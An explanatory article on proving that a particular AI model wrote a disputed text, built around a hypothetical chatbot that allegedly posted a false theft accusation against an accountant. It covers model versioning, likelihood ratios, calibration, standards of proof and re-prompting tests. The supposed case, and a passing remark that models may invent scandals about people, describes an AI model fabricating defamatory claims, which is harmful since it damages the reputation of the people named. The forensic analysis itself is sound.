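# Proving that a particular AI model wrote a particular text

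## What has to be proved, and how AI text is produced

Attributing a text to an AI language model means showing, from evidence, that this model and no other source produced it. Language models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting one small piece of text after another. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the methods, describes attribution as a sorting task, in which one decides whether a person wrote a given sample of text and, if not, which model did. The question tends to come up when the answer could harm someone. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from May 2026, when critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of having used AI. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked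 Claude whether AI had written it. The author was cleared of misconduct.

Suppose an accountant finds a text on a public forum that falsely says she stole from her clients. The man who posted it says a well-known chatbot wrote it on 10 March, when he asked about her. The text is 300 tokens long, or about 220 English words, and survives only as a copy, with no screenshot or shared link. The company that runs the chatbot has updated the model since March, and no log is available. The accountant holds the company responsible, but the company replies that anyone could have typed the text.

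### What "this model wrote it" can mean

The accountant's accusation could be any of five claims:

1. An AI wrote the text, not a person.
2. A model of this provider wrote it, the provider being the company or person that runs a model and serves its output.
3. A model of this family wrote it, a family being a provider's line of related models sold under one name, such as Claude Opus.
4. This version wrote it. A version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers inside a model that training has settled.
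5. This version wrote it under these settings, since the same weights can run with different instructions and controls.

Each claim implies the one above it, so it can't be more probable than that one. If the forum poster made the text up himself, all five claims are false. If an older model of the same family wrote it, only the claims about version and settings are false.

In practice, identifying a text's developer is much easier than identifying the exact model. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers, then showed each text to Claude Fable 5.2 and asked which model had written it, without giving a list of candidates. It named the right developer for 59.9% of the texts, the right family for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%. Even choosing between two known candidates can be hard when they belong to the same family. In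 *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier combining several kinds of textual feature told the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models apart 61% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%.

This order holds for evidence drawn from the text. A trustworthy server record of which version produced the text would prove the narrow claim directly, and the broader ones with it. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with the hardware run those models. The wording of a text may therefore help identify who trained the model, but it provides almost no evidence of whose computer ran it.

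None of the five claims establishes who asked for the text or what happened to it afterwards. The forum poster may have told the chatbot to invent a theft. He may have written the accusation himself and had the chatbot polish it, or received a harmless answer and changed "did not steal" to "stole". That last edit reverses the meaning but affects only three of 220 words, so almost all the statistical traces of the model remain. Desai and colleagues therefore ask separately who had a text's ideas and who wrote its prose, which gives four combinations of human and machine. Definitions of AI prose also differ. The benchmarks they used count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including one set in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold, so a lightly corrected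 letter could count as AI prose in the benchmarks but not as AI-assisted under Pangram's definition.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Models split text into tokens differently, so the number of tokens in a text depends on the model. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens than its predecessor did.

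To write the next token, the model takes in everything so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token at random in accordance with those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula, in which z is a token's score and T a setting called the temperature:

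P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The highest-scoring token's probability rises to about 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 51% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If the tokens of the 300-token answer had a typical probability of 80% each, which is generous, even the model that wrote the accusation would have only about a one in 10^29 chance (0.8^300) of writing it again word for word from the same input.

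The computer calculates its random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. In principle, the same weights, input, settings and seed should therefore reproduce the text, but in practice the scores vary. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned for the first token fluctuated around an average. Scores can vary because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different beginning.

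A chatbot user rarely sees the seed and may not be able to control the temperature. Anthropic notes that Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set it. The model may also reason before it answers, and the service omits the text of that reasoning by default, even though the visible answer depends on it.

The user's question is also only part of the model's input. A product usually puts a system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions, before the question. It may also add earlier turns of the conversation, saved notes about the user (its memory), and web pages it has just retrieved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call the result the assembled context window and note that it usually disappears after the request unless somebody logs it. Its contents can greatly affect the output. In an early run of their experiments,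 Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's command-line coding tool quote the account holder's email address while naming the author of a text that the account holder had written. The address came from the account, so a stranger who sent the same text from another account would have given the model different information.

If the chatbot had retrieved a web page that called the accountant a thief, the model could have produced the words while the accusation came from someone else. If the poster had spent ten earlier turns feeding it rumours, repeating only his question in a new chat would give the model a different input. Pang and colleagues condition the probability of an output y on the user's input, the external context, the model, its training data and its parameters. The accountant has y, but she has only the poster's word for the input and no evidence about the rest.

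### Why a product name does not fix a version

Naming a chatbot and a date may not identify the model that wrote a text, because a product's models can change within days. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT received an updated GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and a new GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March. On 11 March OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models and continued their existing conversations on newer ones, so someone who asked GPT-5.1 a question on the 10th and a follow-up in the same conversation on the 12th got answers from two different models. GPT-5.3 Instant changed again on the 16th, under the same name, to reduce teasers such as "If you want…". On the 18th OpenAI added GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback for paying users who had hit their limits, but did not list it in the model menu.

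Programmers who reach models through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, can often identify the model more exactly, but they too may be using an alias, a name that stays the same while the provider moves it from one version to the next. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports, from DeepSeek's own records, that the alias deepseek-chat pointed to a changing model across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that short names for some earlier Claude models move to the most recent dated version, whereas each identifier from the 4.6 generation on refers to one set of weights that Anthropic promises not to alter. That promise doesn't cover the systems around the weights, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and changes to these occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly.

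Routing, the automatic choice of a model for each request, makes a model's name an even less reliable guide to its version, so a witness who honestly remembers using "GPT-6" has not identified the version. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that sent sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to a different model from the one handling the rest. A year later the menu entry "GPT-6" stood for GPT-6 Sol at most effort levels and GPT-6 Astra at the highest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and a subscriber on the $200 plan who used up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro dropped automatically to a GPT-5.6 model. It is less clear which model users of the free plan got. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 announced GPT-6 Luna for them, but a November copy of the company's help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna. The plan may have changed in between.

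Settings change too. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers and unintentionally lowered the "Extended" setting as well. The note explaining this is dated 4 February, 25 days later. A silent update is a change like this, made without notice to a model or its settings while the product name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall count undisclosed changes to system prompts, safety filters and routing as silent updates, even when the weights don't change.

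It is hard to say how often providers update models without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or less than one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on endpoints serving models with published weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new server software, and the providers who answered the researchers' enquiries declined to give details. It also does not cover chatbots, where outsiders see less. Seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample run both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using at a given time.

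Other companies may also serve the same model, but in a different form. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also round a model's weights to save memory, which slightly shifts its probabilities. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosts, and only one published the precision it used. Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. Such a delay can help an investigator, because outsiders can no longer collect fresh samples from a version with unpublished weights once the last host drops it.

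### A disputed text and a live service

Much of the research on identifying models is about determining which model is behind a running service, where the investigator can choose the questions. This is a different problem from the accountant's. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes these active methods from passive ones, which work on existing text. One active tool, LLMmap, sends a service eight specially written queries and tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Model equality testing, as *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes it, sends the same requests to a service and to a reference model and compares the two distributions of answers. The method in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses only the first token of each reply, but it needs the distribution of that token, so the investigator has to query the service repeatedly.

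An investigator cannot query an old text. It is a single draw from an unknown distribution, produced in reply to a prompt that the investigator did not choose and may not know. Even if LLMmap established beyond doubt which model the chatbot runs today, the accountant would still need evidence that the same model was running on 10 March, and separate evidence that it, rather than the poster, wrote these 220 words. The tool might also miss an update in between, because its makers designed the queries to be insensitive to small changes in a model, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. Active methods could still help if somebody had fingerprinted the service in early March. The result would narrow the candidate set, which is the list of all the sources, human and machine, that could have produced the text, but the poster would still be on it. Choosing among the remaining sources means comparing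 how probable the evidence is if one of them wrote the text with how probable it is if another did. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio.

### What an investigator may hold

What an investigator can establish depends heavily on their access to the model and its records, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise AI forensics around three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights and training records, and normally requires working for the company that made the model. Grey-box access covers deployment records, such as server logs, system prompts, retrieved documents and settings, but not the weights. A business that builds its service on another company's model typically has this level of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. They treat these as rough types, since a real investigator may have logs but no system prompt, or weights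 but no training data. They offer their procedure as a starting framework that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real cases.

The accountant has slightly less than black-box access, because she has an output but only an alleged input. The company has the weights, unless it has deleted the March version, and may have logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar pattern in AI incidents generally, where the evidence closest to the event, such as the assembled context, disappears first, and the provider holds the evidence that lasts. In this case, the provider also has a reason to deny the claim. They identify version attestation as a missing tool. This is a signed and time-stamped record that ties an output to the exact version and settings that produced it. Without such a record, an outsider who tests the chatbot today has to assume it is still the system that answered in March, and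 the accountant knows it is not.

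## How to weigh evidence that a model wrote a text

Without a log, the accountant has only clues. The text may contain the chatbot's favourite phrases, or a detection program may identify the chatbot's model as the author. Forensic scientists weigh such clues with the likelihood ratio, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) recommends for every discipline, whether the trace is DNA, broken glass or a voice. The expert divides the probability of the findings if one side's account is true by their probability if the other side's is true, so a ratio of 1 means that the findings favour neither side. In *Strength of linguistic text evidence*, Ishihara (2017) found that authorship analysis was well behind other forensic fields in adopting this method.

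### From a ratio to a probability

The ratio alone does not tell anyone how probable it is that the model wrote the text. That also depends on how probable it was before the expert looked, and Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, connects the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 5 means odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds reflect everything known except the new findings, and the posterior odds include those findings too. Ishihara works through an example with a likelihood ratio of about 28. If the two accounts were equally probable beforehand, this ratio makes the favoured one 96.6% probable. If the prior odds for that account were 1 to 1,000, the same ratio raises its probability to only 2.7%.

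Suppose that 40 models could have written the accusation, each equally likely, and that the findings are 100 times more probable if model A wrote it than if any one of the others did. The prior odds on A are 1 to 39. Multiplying by 100 gives posterior odds of 100 to 39, which is a probability of 100/139, or about 72%. Each of the other 39 models has less than a 1% chance, but together they have a 28% chance. The result also depends on the assumption that all 40 models were equally likely at the start. If the poster had an account with only one chatbot, and that chatbot ran on model A, a court might reasonably start with a 50% probability for A, and the same findings would raise it to 99%.

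The same formula works with a classifier's error rates. Suppose a classifier attributes to model A 98% of the texts A wrote (its hit rate) and 2% of the texts A did not write (its false-attribution rate). When it attributes a text to A, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.02, or 49. If the probability that A wrote the text was 1 in 50 beforehand, the prior odds are 1 to 49 and the posterior odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. For example, if A wrote 100 of 5,000 texts, the classifier attributes 98 of those 100 to A and also 98 of the other 4,900, so half of its attributions to A are wrong. When it does not attribute a text to A, the likelihood ratio is 1/49, and the probability that A wrote the text falls from 2% to about 0.04%.

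The false-attribution rate matters far more here than the hit rate. A perfect hit rate would raise the ratio only from 49 to 50, while halving the false-attribution rate would double it. But a small test gives an imprecise estimate of a low error rate. If the 2% came from one mistake in 50 texts, the true rate could plausibly be 10%, which would cut the ratio to about 10 and the probability that A wrote the text to about 17%.

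### What the expert may say

The expert may state the ratio, but the court sets the prior and reaches the verdict. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for criminal cases in England and Wales, experts report how much more probable their observations would be on one account than on the other. The judge or jury decides whether the account is true from all the evidence, including evidence the expert has never seen. Ishihara gives two reasons for this division. The logical reason is that experts cannot calculate the posterior odds without knowing the court's prior odds. The legal reason is that experts who stated posterior odds would be taking over the decision about guilt.

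It is easy to confuse "the findings are 49 times more probable if model A wrote the text" with "it is 49 times more probable that model A wrote the text". In the classifier example, the first statement is true, but the probability that A wrote the text is only 50%. Confusing them is called the transposed conditional or the prosecutor's fallacy. The company could make the opposite mistake and argue that the result is worthless because the classifier also attributes 98 texts by other sources to A. But the result has raised the probability that A wrote the text from 2% to 50%.

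On ENFSI's sample verbal scale, a likelihood ratio between 10 and 100 provides "moderate support" and one between 1,000 and 10,000 "strong support". These terms describe only how strongly the findings support an account, so an expert could correctly report moderate support for an account that is 97% probable or for one that is 3% probable. The Forensic Science Regulator limits how precisely experts may state a ratio. They may give two significant figures if they have a large, relevant data set, only an order of magnitude if their data are limited, and only words if they are relying on experience alone.

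The ratio also has to bear on the question the parties dispute. ENFSI describes a case in which a suspect has the victim's DNA on his hands and explains it by innocent social contact. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is, so a very large ratio for its source would only mislead the court. The accountant could face the same problem if the company concedes that its model wrote the words but replies that the poster told it to invent a theft. Even a ratio of a million for that model would then be irrelevant. The expert would have to compare the probability of the text given a neutral question with its probability given a request for a false accusation.

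### The three standards of proof

The posterior probability required depends on the kind of case. Most civil lawsuits in the United States, including ordinary claims for defamation or breach of contract, require a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim is more probable than not. Some civil cases where more than money is at stake, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital or ending a parent's rights, require clear and convincing evidence, which means the claim is highly probable. Many states also require it for fraud. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. English courts generally use two standards. Civil claims must be proved on the balance of probabilities, and a jury in a criminal case must be "sure" of guilt.

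Nearly everyone agrees that preponderance of the evidence means a probability above 50%, but no other standard of proof has an agreed number. Legal writers often put clear and convincing evidence at around 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90%, 95% or more. Courts have not settled on any of these figures and generally avoid giving juries a number.

Model A's 72% would therefore satisfy the ordinary civil standard, but it is slightly below 75% and well below any threshold proposed for criminal cases. The classifier's 50% fails even in a civil case, because the party that has to prove the claim loses if the two sides are equally likely to be right. The table gives the ratio each example would need to reach a given probability.

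| Probability to reach | Ratio needed with 40 equally likely models | Ratio needed with a prior of 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | Just over 39 | Just over 49 |
| 75% | 117 | 147 |
| 90% | 351 | 441 |
| 95% | 741 | 931 |
| 99% | 3,861 | 4,851 |

A single clue probably isn't strong enough for the last row. The Forensic Science Regulator considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for one observation unless the expert has a relevant, high-quality data set. A prosecutor would have to shorten the list of candidates first or find a second kind of evidence.

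A calculated probability above 50% does not always satisfy a court. In 1945 the highest court of Massachusetts rejected the claim of a driver who had hit a parked car while avoiding a bus she could not identify. The defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street, so the odds favoured her, but the judges wanted evidence about that particular bus. They might object in the same way to a probability of 72% that came mainly from counting candidates. Findings from the disputed text itself would be harder to dismiss on those grounds.

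### Who else could have written it

The 72% also assumes that one of the 40 models must have written the text. In general, if πᵢ is the prior probability of source i and pᵢ is the probability of the findings if source i wrote the text, then

P(A wrote it, given the findings) = π_A p_A / Σᵢ πᵢ pᵢ

where the sum runs over the candidate set. Leaving a source off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero. No finding can then point to it, however well it fits, and the remaining candidates divide its share among them.

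The most obvious omission is the poster. Suppose that, before considering the findings, the court thinks it equally likely that he wrote the accusation and that one of the 40 models did. If the findings are 100 times more probable if model A wrote it than if he did, A's probability falls from 72% to 56%. If they are only 10 times more probable, perhaps because he reads chatbot answers all day and has begun to write like a chatbot, A's probability falls to 19%.

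Overlooking a model that resembles A can distort the result in a similar way. Developers sometimes train one model on another's output (distillation), and the new model can pick up the older one's style. If one such model joins the original 40 with the same starting chance as the rest, A's probability drops from 72% to 53% when the findings are twice as probable for A as for its imitator, and to 42% when they are equally probable for both. An expert who left out the imitator may therefore have measured every ratio correctly and still have given the court an inflated figure. As ENFSI points out, the two propositions in a likelihood ratio can both be false, so a ratio of 1,000 for model A over model B is compatible with a human author.

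An expert can also inflate a ratio by choosing a weak alternative. ENFSI warns that a vague alternative such as "he has nothing to do with it" might produce the largest possible ratio. In the accountant's case, this would mean comparing model A with English prose in general. Many chatbots would fit the text better than general prose does, so a high ratio would be little evidence for A in particular. ENFSI also wants experts to write down what they expect to find under each explanation before they examine anything. Here that would mean choosing the candidates and the features to count before opening the disputed text.

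The comparison texts must also suit the case. *Authorship Verification based on the Likelihood Ratio of Grammar Models* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) cites tests of a method that checks whether a disputed text is closer to the suspected author's writing than to other people's. On chat logs, the method was right 92% of the time when the other people's texts were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, barely better than guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles. By the same reasoning, the accountant's expert should collect short answers about named people from every candidate model, and forum posts by human authors.

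Evidence that is too weak to support a narrow claim can still support a broad one. Suppose four of the 40 models belong to one family, and the findings are equally probable for each of these four and 100 times more probable than for any of the other 36. The probability that a model in the family wrote the text is then 400/436, or 92%, but the probability for each version in it is only 23%. The accountant could win on the claim that a model of this family wrote the text and lose on the claim that the March version did.

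### Whether a ratio of 100 is worth 100

So far we have assumed that the ratios are correct. Real software usually produces a score, and a score of 0.98 does not mean a 98% probability or a ratio of 49. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, a 2026 paper on detecting AI-generated speech, makes this point about detectors that give scores between 0 and 1. Calibration turns scores into ratios that accurately measure the strength of the evidence. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, compare it to weather forecasting, where a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

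The analyst usually starts by running the software on texts of known origin, some by the suspected author and some by others. The analyst then fits a straight line, log ratio = a + b × score, that best separates the two groups, and uses it to convert the disputed text's score into a log ratio.

To check the result, researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, on a further set of texts whose authors they know:

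Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over true attributions + average of log₂(1 + LR) over false ones]

A true attribution here is a comparison in which the suspected author wrote the text. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 provides no information and has a Cllr of 1. Lower is better, and anything above 1 is misleading. Confident mistakes carry a large penalty. If the author did write the text, the penalty is 0.014 for a ratio of 100 and 6.7 for a ratio of 1/100. The imaginary classifier with ratios of 49 and 1/49 would have a Cllr of 0.14. If its maker advertised ratios of 10,000 and 1/10,000 instead, it would make the same number of mistakes, but its Cllr would rise to 0.27.

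Published figures for human authors are mostly worse than 0.14, especially for short texts. Ishihara combined three methods and tested them on chat messages that 115 men, later convicted of sexual offences, had sent to undercover police officers in the United States. The Cllr was 0.54 with 500 tokens in each sample compared, 0.42 with 1,000 and 0.15 with 1,500. It rose to 0.20 with 2,500 because a few pairs of texts by different men received very high ratios. By contrast, a neural network in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) reached 0.0225 on data comparable to an earlier study's glass measurements. The accountant's text has 300 tokens, fewer than any sample that Ishihara tested.

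Ishihara's best system also produced some absurdly high ratios. The highest was above 10²², stronger than DNA evidence, from a database of 115 people. Ratios this high come from the tails of the statistical distributions, where the model has almost no data and has to extrapolate. Ishihara therefore applied a method that limits the ratios according to the size of the database and the system's performance, and the highest ratio it allowed was about 28. An expert who offers the accountant a ratio in the millions from a few hundred test texts should have to explain why no such limit applies.

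Calibration takes a lot of suitable data, which a real case may not supply. Barlow and colleagues tried to avoid a separate calibration step. They started from LambdaG, a method introduced by Nini and colleagues. It replaces words about the topic with grammatical labels, then adds up, token by token, how much better the suspected author's grammar predicts the text than other people's grammar does. The raw totals are far too large. A total of 4 should mean a ratio of 10,000, and many totals lay between 50 and 100. Barlow and colleagues suspected repetition, since the tenth use of a habit is weaker evidence than the first but adds just as much to the total. One of their corrections divides the total by the square root of the text's length, and the other multiplies it by the share of tokens that occur only once.

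Across 15 collections of English texts, the second correction beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests. On the twelve collections taken from earlier work, ordinary calibration gave Cllr values from 0.219 for chat logs to 0.888 for academic papers, and the second correction gave 0.226 and 0.777 on those two collections. Ordinary calibration sometimes gave a Cllr above 1 when it had only 40 or 60 example comparisons to learn from. The corrections were steadier, although the one based on single-use tokens failed on text messages when the known author had supplied only about 100 tokens. Barlow and colleagues have not proved mathematically why the corrections work, and an expert would still have to validate them for each case.

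These figures are for people and may not apply to AI models. Models should be easier in one respect, because an investigator can generate thousands of example answers from a version that is still available. The March version of the accountant's chatbot may no longer be available, and an investigator who calibrated on its successor would have to assume that the two write alike.

### When two clues count twice

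An expert with two findings would like to multiply their ratios. This is correct only if the findings are independent on each account, meaning that once one assumes who wrote the text, learning the first finding does not change the probability of the second. The general rule is

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Multiplying the ratios from two tests overstates the evidence when the tests partly measure the same thing. Suppose a style classifier gives model A a ratio of 100 against each of its 39 rivals. The expert then uses the models' weights to calculate how likely each was to produce these exact tokens, and gets another ratio of 100 for A. Multiplying gives 10,000 and a probability of 99.6%, but the tests overlap because the phrases a model uses most are largely the tokens to which it assigns high probability. If the second test adds only a factor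 of 3 once the expert knows the result of the first, the combined ratio is 300 and the probability is 88%. If it adds nothing, the probability stays at 72%. The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts against this double-counting, and adds that a jury or investigator may be unable to spot it without help.

Deliberate imitation makes the problem worse. Barlow and colleagues recall the English case of Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in his wife Debbie's name. He had noticed that she used many semicolons, and he used even more. A method that treats every semicolon as new evidence would more strongly favor Debbie as the author each time he typed one. Someone who wants to blame a chatbot could overuse its best-known phrases in the same way.

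Overlapping clues can still be worth combining if the expert measures the overlap. Ishihara did this with a weighted sum of the scores from three methods, choosing the weights on texts of known authorship so that a habit detected by all three would not be counted three times. With 1,500 tokens, the combination lowered the Cllr from 0.35 for the best single method to 0.15. With 2,500 tokens, it lowered the Cllr only from 0.21 to 0.20. To combine a style test with a test based on the model's weights, an expert would need to run both on the same set of texts from every candidate.

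Evidence of a different kind overlaps less with a style test. If a server log shows that the chatbot answered a question about the accountant on 10 March, an error in the log would normally be unrelated to the text's wording, so it is reasonable to multiply the two ratios. A screenshot from the poster is harder to combine with a style test. If he made up the accusation himself and faked the screenshot, the style test could expose him. If he had the same model write the accusation in another conversation and pasted it into a fake screenshot, the style would match as well as in a genuine answer, so the test would not help rule out that explanation.

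## Putting the prompt to the model again

The obvious way to check the forum poster's story is to ask the chatbot about the accountant again and see whether it calls her a thief. Re-prompting means putting the same or a similar prompt to a model and comparing its answers with the disputed text. Anyone with an account can do it without the model's weights, the logs or the company's help. But each answer is a random draw, so a single attempt is almost no evidence. A useful test involves running the prompt many times, doing the same on rival models, and deciding beforehand what would count as a match.

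### Setting up the test

The best prompt is the exact one the poster says he typed. If he remembers only the gist, the tester has to try several wordings and report the results for each separately. The accusation against the accountant might never appear in replies to "Who is she?" but appear often in replies to "Has anyone complained about her?"

The prompt must not contain the disputed wording. "Is it true that she stole from her clients?" already supplies the crime and the victims, so almost any model might repeat them. Pasting in the first half of the accusation and asking for the rest spoils the test in the same way. To check a milder prompt, the tester can put other accountants' names into it. If the model accuses them just as often, the accusation probably doesn't depend on anything the model has learned or looked up about her. (Pasting in the whole text and asking the chatbot whether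 it wrote it is a different test, which relies on the model's judgement of authorship.)

A new account has no saved memory to influence the result, but notes or earlier conversations in the poster's own account may have affected the March answer. If he agrees, the tester should use both accounts. He may have discussed the accusation with the chatbot since then, and it could have saved a note about it. Web search can also affect the result on either account, because a chatbot that looks up the accountant today may find the forum post and repeat it. Turning search off prevents this, but it also changes the input if the March answer relied on search.

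The tester should also use the same product, since a model can behave differently in different products, even under the same name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026, none of which affected the API. On 4 March, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium. From 16 to 20 April, the tool's system prompt included an instruction to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. If a tester used the API to check a 220-word text that the tool produced that week, the test would have lacked an instruction that made an answer that long less likely.

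The tester's software can distort the answers. In the data behind *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, 83% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers to one group of questions were cut off mid-sentence by a 1,024-token limit, and 136 answers from GPT-5.2 came back empty.

Finally, the tester has to define a match before seeing any answers. The strictest definition requires the same words. A looser one might count any answer that states as fact that the accountant took clients' money, but exclude answers that only mention a complaint or confuse her with someone else. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which answer should sort them.

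### Why failing to reproduce the words proves little

The one-in-10^29 chance of an exact repeat assumed a typical probability of 80% per token. If the average log-probability is −0.5, using natural logarithms, the typical probability is 61% (e^−0.5), and the chance of getting all 300 tokens again falls to

e^(−0.5 × 300) = e^−150 ≈ 10^−65

A trillion runs would raise the chance of an exact repeat to only about one in 10^53. The tester will therefore fail to reproduce the text whether or not the model wrote it, so the likelihood ratio for that failure is practically 1. If the company runs the prompt 1,000 times and never gets these words, that is practically no evidence that its model didn't write them. Failure would be stronger evidence for a very short answer. A five-token answer with the same average would recur in about 8% of runs, so 100 runs without it would be strong evidence that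 the model didn't write it, provided nothing else had changed.

The model can make the same claim in different words, so claims are worth counting too. If the model makes the accusation with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 100 runs produce no accusation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 runs without an accusation, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If the 100 runs are split evenly among five wordings, each gets only 20, so the rate for any one wording could be as high as 14%.

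A rate of 3% casts some doubt on the poster's account if he says he asked once, because he would have needed some luck to get the accusation. But someone who asks 50 times at that rate has a 78% chance of getting at least one accusation, and he may have posted only that one. The number of times he asked therefore matters almost as much as the rate, and without a log only he knows it.

### Different answers at temperature zero

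Some services let a tester set the temperature to 0, which removes the random draw, but the answers still vary.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to calculate each score, and the software chooses the order partly based on how many requests it is processing together. That number, the batch size, depends on how busy the server is, so identical requests can get slightly different scores and, when the top scores are nearly tied, different tokens.

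To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

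Once two answers to the same prompt differ, they rarely match again for long. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a Llama model one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512, but after the first difference most had almost no further run of matching tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips can also change the answers, especially from models that reason first, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

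The batch-independent routines are slower, which is probably why few services use them. In a test by Thinking Machines, an improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole server's output fell by 56%.

For a text written at temperature 0, the tester should look at where the new answers first differ from it. In the Feynman experiment, even the most common answer would have had only about an 8% chance of being repeated in full on the next run, but the first 102 tokens were the same every time. If a disputed text differed from every new answer at the first word, that would be good evidence against the named model, as long as the prompt, version and settings were all correct. Most chatbot text is written at a higher temperature, so this comparison wouldn't help the accountant.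 Fixing the seed as well requires control of the model, and is part of replay with the weights.

### Why success is also limited

Now suppose the chatbot calls the accountant a thief in 12 of 100 runs. The company can no longer argue that its model would never write the accusation, but the result doesn't prove that the model wrote it on 10 March.

Rival models provide the missing comparison. If another company's chatbot makes the same accusation in 10 of 100 runs, the likelihood ratio between the two is only about 1.2. Both models may have learned from the same web pages, or may tend to invent scandals when they know little about a person. If the rival makes no accusation in 100 runs, its true rate could still be 3% by the rule of three, which gives a ratio of 4 rather than the infinite ratio calculated from the raw counts. The first model's rate is uncertain too. The Wilson interval, a standard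 margin of error for proportions, puts it between 7% and 20%, so the ratio could be little more than 2. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses the same interval when rerunning AI agents to find which step caused a failure, and reports how often a rerun matches the original rather than assuming it will.

More runs would narrow these margins, but they wouldn't rule out the possibility that the poster typed the accusation himself. The tester can hardly use him as a control. Other people's forum posts about accountants give only a rough idea of how probable this accusation would be if he had invented it. If he has a grudge against her, it might be quite probable.

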